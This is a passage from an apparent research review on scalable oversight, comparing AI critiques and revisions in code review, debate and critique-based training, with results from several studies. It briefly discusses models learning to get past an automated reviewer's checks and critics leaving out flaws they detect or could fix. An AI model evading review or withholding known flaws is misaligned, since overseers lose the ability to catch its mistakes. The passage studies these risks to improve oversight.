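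People's preferences among patches may also work against small, informative diffs. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant saw four real security vulnerabilities in Java code, with two patches for each, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both patches passed the tests. The participants rated the patches, picked one and explained their choice.

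Four ratings predicted which patch a participant would pick. For each extra point on a five-point scale, the odds of picking a patch rose by these factors:

| Participant's rating of the patch | Factor |
|---|---|
| It preserves what the code already does | 2.6 |
| I understand how it removes the vulnerability | 2.5 |
| It removes the vulnerability | 2.1 |
| It needs no further changes | 1.9 |

Participants valued understanding a repair about as much as believing that it worked. A patch's comments strongly influenced the choice of 82% of participants, by their own rating, while only 43% said the same of the number of changed lines. This puts a bare diff at a disadvantage, and a critique that explained the change could help.

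Participants also liked patches with extra safeguards. In about 16% of the explanations they praised better error handling, and in another 6% they praised a patch for covering more cases. Most of the needless edits in the over-editing study discussed earlier were broad checks of this kind. Training a reviser on these preferences might therefore teach it to add changes that make its diffs harder to use as warnings.

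Iannone and colleagues measured which patches people preferred, not whether they could spot a bad one. Some participants admitted to guessing, and one wasn't sure the rejected patch would run. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the patches. Participants tended to switch to the patch labeled as human. Most didn't mention the label when they explained their choices, but a few admitted the bias.

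### What people do with comments

OpenAI's automatic reviewer writes comments on code changes. Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of these comments, according to *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account by the software company ZenML. In a talk about the same system, Trębacz and colleagues said that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive.

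OpenAI's 52.7% is not comparable with Meta's 19.75%. OpenAI counted any change an author made in response to a model's comment, while Meta counted how often authors used a model's patch to address a human's comment. An author who agrees with a comment but writes their own fix counts as a success only in OpenAI's measure.

To keep developers' trust, OpenAI chose to make its reviewer precise, even if it missed some bugs. This is an example of the high bar for commenting described earlier.

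Trębacz and colleagues warn that developers may rely too heavily on the reviewer and that models may learn to get past its checks. The reviewer and the code writer are both part of the same Codex model, so they are likely to share some habits, and the reviewer may fail to flag or fix mistakes that come from those habits.

The share of comments that developers act on doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer failed to flag. A company could estimate that number by having a second model revise a sample of the changes that received no comment, then running the original and revised versions on generated inputs. A person would need to check only the cases where the outputs differ. Meta's experience suggests showing that person the input and both outputs first, and hiding the patch until they ask for it.

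## Revisions in debate and critique-based oversight

An overseer can run a program and its revision and see where their outputs differ, but it can't do that with a legal argument or a research proposal. The main proposals for overseeing such work are critique-based oversight and debate. Both assume that a model will report the flaws it detects and that a weaker judge can check those reports.

Irving and colleagues describe a good answer as one that survives every objection, but in practice it only has to survive the objections a critic makes. Suppose the 1,000 flawed outputs in the four-cell table go to a judge that recognizes every valid criticism but cannot find flaws on its own. The judge rejects the 600 outputs whose flaws the critiques flagged and accepts the other 400. The critic's revisions would have repaired 120 of those 400, but the judge sees only critiques, so the model that wrote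 the outputs earns full reward for them. Giving users the revisions would improve the answers they receive, but training would still reward the flawed originals.

### Whether debate would bring the flaws out

A defender of debate can reply that the discrimination-critique gap arises because the models have no incentive to point out flaws. Saunders and colleagues trained their 2022 models only to imitate human-written examples, and they note that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. In a debate, a critic wins by exposing flaws, so it can lose the reward if it leaves one out. That incentive should help if the model withholds doubtful criticisms or doesn't look for a certain kind of flaw.

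CriticGPT, the GPT-4-based critic that McAleese and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2024, partly supports this reply. Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They were meant to keep bugs that an existing critic had missed in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't enforce this strictly. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques they would rank highly. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ordinary ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs. Rewarding a model for good critiques can therefore get it to report many more flaws than only asking it to. But the study didn't compare the critiques with the same model's revisions, so it doesn't show how many flaws CriticGPT could fix but didn't flag.

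The reply is weaker for knowledge that a model can't put into words. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debater that has to argue for the most likely next word in a document. The debater may favor one word because of many small statistical patterns that it can't explain, while a less likely word is easy to argue for. Training could then reward it for choosing the less likely word. By the same reasoning, a critic that detects a flaw it can't explain may do better by attacking something else, even if its revision would remove the flaw. Debate training would then make its critiques more persuasive but not more complete.

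### What stated critiques do for people

Critiques help people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every problem they could find in summaries of long passages. Some of the summaries came from a model, some from people trying to write good ones, and some from people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. In one condition, labelers also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt or edit.

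With the critiques, labelers found the planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% without them. Each figure has a standard error of about five points. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labelers, so the assisted labelers were not simply accepting whatever the model wrote. With the critiques, labelers also found a problem in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional problems were minor.

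Even with the model's critiques, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The percentages don't show whether the critiques omitted these flaws or the labelers overlooked critiques that named them. If the critiques omitted them, asking the model to revise each misleading summary directly would have shown whether it could fix the flaws anyway. Saunders and colleagues published the summaries, the planted flaws and the critiques, so researchers could run a similar test with a current model.

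CriticGPT made the cost of a longer list of complaints clearer. Critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues generated many candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest

score = predicted human rating + λ × (number of passages criticized).

A larger λ favors longer critiques, which contain more real bugs and more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training other models. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and their critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer imaginary ones.

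When CriticGPT reported a problem in the supposedly flawless ChatGPT training data mentioned earlier, McAleese and colleagues showed the critique to a second person. In 24% of cases, that person found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who worked without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. Still, most of the tasks did not involve programming, so what CriticGPT had learned from inserted bugs carried over to other work.

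### Debate with a weaker model as judge

In many proposals, a model takes the human judge's place. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this arrangement on competitive-programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract colored-grid puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge had only the proposer's answer and arguments.

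Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The F1 score for correct answers combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct answers it identifies. The score for incorrect answers works the same way. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked something out for itself instead of summarizing the arguments, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

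| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
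| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The size of the gain depends on the prompt. For the larger Qwen pairing, it fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it reduced false acceptance by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and hardly changed false rejection. This is useful for training, because false acceptance rewards a model for bad work.

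Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. At least for judging finished answers, a single critique did as well as a full debate, though rebuttals might still help train debaters.

Debate helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, because neither was met in the two pairings where debate failed. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, describes a case in which the judge failed to check. A gpt-oss program gave the right result for every input except n = 0, and the critic pointed out the error. The judge confidently rejected the objection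 after writing a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case. The program contained no such case and printed 4.

These results also show that judges' accuracy depends heavily on what the critic leaves out. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's message scored within three points of the critic, so they largely inherited its strengths and mistakes. The critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers rather than invented objections. Revisions might have exposed some of the flaws the critics missed, but the experiment didn't include any.

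### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

Most debate experiments, including this one, score only the judge's verdict, so a rejection counts as a success even if the judge never noticed the real flaw. Recchia and colleagues built the *FindTheFlaws* datasets to show when this happens. The datasets contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and experts marked or described the errors in the flawed ones. Models had to judge each solution and identify any error, and another model compared their explanations with the experts' notes.

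In a later version with newer models, Recchia and colleagues (2026) reported these results for the best model on each measure:

| Material | Verdicts (F1) | Flawed items where the model identified the expert's error |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Mathematics and science problems that use theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% |

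The columns use different measures, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other. The last column also includes flawed items that the model wrongly accepted, so it isn't the share of rejections based on the real error. Comparing models is more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it identified the actual error less often, so it probably made some of its correct rejections for the wrong reason.

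Tang and colleagues give a more direct estimate from CriticBench, an older benchmark that scores critics by their verdicts. Human evaluators found that 26.0% of all critiques reached the right verdict but were of low quality. Since 81.3% of all verdicts were right, about a third of the correct verdicts came with a poor critique. That share is far higher than in Farrag's review of newer models, where nearly every explanation identified the planted bug, but the programs in that review were short and the bugs easy.

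Models are especially bad at criticizing arguments that reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments that correctly classified a program as sound or faulty but contained mistakes. The best model identified the mistake in only 40% of them. Human programmers agreed with the reference explanation 26% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what is wrong with such arguments. A judge in a debate faces the same problem when a critic correctly says an answer is wrong but gives a mistaken reason.

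Revisions could help overseers detect such objections. If the critic complains about one passage but, when separately asked to revise the text directly, leaves that passage alone and corrects another, the overseer has reason to doubt that the complaint describes the real flaw. The mismatch gives the overseer a second passage to examine before accepting the critic's explanation, though it isn't proof, since a model can also identify a flaw and fail to repair it.

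### Judging a claim and judging a revision

A critique gives the judge a claim to check, while a revision adds a second answer to assess. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help labelers compare answers, but found comparisons harder to work with than looking for flaws. Critiques can also be hard to judge. Labelers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, no more often than they agreed on which of two answers was better.

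A judge comparing a large revision with the original has to accept or reject many changes at once. If the revision corrects one paragraph and spoils another, the best answer may be a mixture of the two versions, and a judge who picks the revision hasn't learned which change mattered. The comparison is easy only when the diff is small and the judge can assess the change without studying everything around it. Bugs that involve many distant lines are difficult for both critique and revision. McAleese and colleagues warn that such bugs may be hard to locate or explain, so a critic may leave them out. A revision that repairs them will have a scattered diff.

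In one of Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, debate narrowed the dispute to two points that the judge could check. The task is to build a tree, a branching structure that starts from a single node, given the number of nodes, n, and a total, s. Each node's subtree consists of that node and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to s. Some totals are impossible, and the proposer's program tried to detect them by checking whether s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tested the sample inputs and an easy special case and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1 and gave an input on which the program fails. The judge confirmed both points and rejected the program.

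Suppose instead that the critique had missed this flaw but a direct revision had fixed it. The diff might have been a single changed line, shown here in invented code:

```
- if s < n:
+ if s < 2*n - 1:
```

The two versions disagree only when s is at least n but less than 2n − 1. For three nodes, that means a total of 3 or 4. The judge can draw every possible tree with three nodes, because there are only two shapes:

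- In a chain, the subtrees have 3, 2 and 1 nodes, for a total of 6.
- With two nodes directly below the first, the subtrees have 3, 1 and 1 nodes, for a total of 5.

No tree has a total of 3 or 4, so the old line lets impossible requests through. The judge can reach this conclusion without reading the rest of the program or knowing how to prove the general formula.

The diff still leaves the judge with more work than the critique did, because it contains neither a failing input nor a reason. The overseer could ask a model to explain the changed line, with the precautions described earlier, and give the explanation to the judge as an ordinary objection. The proposer could then defend the old line against it. Settling this dispute would not rule out other bugs in the program. If the revision had used a different method to build the tree, the judge would have had to compare two programs instead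 of examining a single line.

A small diff might also have helped in the debate about n = 0, where the judge wrongly believed that the original program had a special case for zero. If the revision had added one, the judge could have seen that the original had none.

### Scoring and training critics by the revisions they lead to

Some researchers assess critiques by what happens when a model acts on them instead of judging them directly. *RealCritic*, the benchmark described earlier, for example, scores critiques by the corrections that follow them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could ignore the old solution and write a new one, so they adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this. The check makes the score more meaningful, but unflagged repairs still count as successful critiques.

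Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization, the method in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, turns the same idea into a reward. A critic writes several critiques of an answer y₀. For each critique c, another model writes M revisions, y₁ to y_M, and a judge model compares each with the original. The reward is

reward(c) = (1/M) × [PS(y₁, y₀) + … + PS(y_M, y₀)],

where PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. With five revisions, of which three win, one ties and one loses, the critique earns 0.7. The study used five revisions per critique and had the judge compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

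The method improved the critics it trained. These are the average scores across five kinds of task when LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was the critic, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| How the revision came about | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The answering model refined its own answer directly | 72.6 |
| Critic before this training | 70.8 |
| Critic trained on a model's preferences between critiques | 72.3 |
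| Critic trained on the results of revisions | 81.1 |

Before training, the critic's comments led to slightly worse revisions than the answering models produced on their own. Much of a critique's reward can therefore come from the reviser's ability. The gain of about ten points shows that the reward also depends on the critique, but the critic could earn it by giving useful general advice or a better answer, without describing what was wrong with the old one.

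This reward gives the critic little reason to name a flaw that the reviser would repair anyway. It works better when the reviser needs to be told about the flaw, since a precise critique might then earn 0.8 and a vague one 0.3. Training would therefore teach the critic to name only the flaws that the reviser can't repair alone. Subtracting the score for revision without a critique would not help, because it would lower the rewards for precise and vague critiques by the same amount. Using a weaker reviser should help, since it would depend more on the critique. A weak judge in a debate has a similar advantage as a source of reward, because it can't make up for what the critic leaves out.

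*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* uses a weak model's critiques to improve a strong model that the weak model could not reliably judge. The weak model criticizes the strong model's answers, and the strong model revises them. The method keeps only relevant and useful critiques that lead to correct revisions. It then trains the strong model to predict, without seeing the critique, what it would have predicted after seeing it. The critic only has to point the strong model in a helpful direction, for instance by suggesting that it check a boundary case, and can do so without identifying every error or knowing the right answer.

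Before any such training, critiques from a model with 3.8 billion parameters appeared to help one with 14 billion. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the larger model's first attempts passed 61.6% of the time, and its revisions passed 72.1%. The study did not test revision without a critique, so some of the improvement may come from the model simply taking a second look at its answer.

Another part of the study supports this suspicion. With 16 attempts per problem on IFEval, at least one fresh answer passed on 77.8% of problems, and at least one revised answer passed on 90.8%. Using one of the 16 critiques, picked at random, to revise all 16 answers still gave 88.5%. Even a critique chosen, where possible, because it had turned a right answer into a wrong one gave 88.0%. Most of the improvement on IFEval therefore did not require a good critique of the particular answer. The content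 of the critique mattered more on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model's usual critiques raised the result from 83.8% to 90.4%, but a critique chosen for harm in the same way gave 83.3%.

Even a critique that passes the relevance check may describe one flaw while the revision fixes another. The method also requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct, which overseers often don't know. After training, the strong model can produce the improved answers without critiques. Users may get better work, but overseers get no further explanation of the remaining flaws.

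### When debating agents revise their answers

In some systems, several agents answer a question, look at one another's answers and revise their own. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, found that these revisions are hard for a judge to interpret as evidence that the first answers were wrong. Models answered multiple-choice questions, saw how a group of supposed peers had voted, and answered again. Hu called a revision harmful if the model abandoned a right answer and beneficial if it abandoned a wrong one. The beneficial category is generous, because it includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

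In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a girl's hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers all chose the reverse, and the model switched to their answer. To block this revision and allow good ones, a filter would have to recognize that the first answer was right. Hu points out that, among answers that changed, identifying the harmful revisions is always the same task as identifying the original answers that were right.

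A model's confidence and internal activations only partly indicate whether its answer is right. Hu measured these signals with AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. A filter based on confidence could catch about 95% of harmful revisions, but only by also blocking most of the beneficial ones.

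Hu also steered the models' activations to raise or lower their confidence in their first answers. Within a practical range, this changed how often they revised, but helpful and harmful revisions rose and fell together. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, the changes in the two rates differed by less than five percentage points. The models' written reasons were no help either, as a classifier that read them scored 0.46, about the same as guessing.

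The result applies most directly to revisions made under social pressure. The peers gave only votes, without arguments or evidence, so the models had little to base a good explanation on. A critic that provides a failing input gives the reviser something new to check. The result also covers only signals from the model itself. An outside test, such as the fix-guided filter for code, can distinguish helpful from harmful changes without relying on the model's confidence.

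Exchanging answers can also make a group's shared mistakes worse. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time when most agents started with the right answer, but only 0% to 32% of the time when most started with a wrong one. Increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 made no difference, and when only a minority had the right answer, the majority usually outvoted it.

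Models made about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions when their peers all gave the same wrong answer as when the peers disagreed. An overseer that wants to use revisions as evidence should therefore collect each model's critique and revision before the models see one another's answers. Elasky and colleagues' debates had a similar safeguard, because debaters wrote each round's messages simultaneously and could not change sides.
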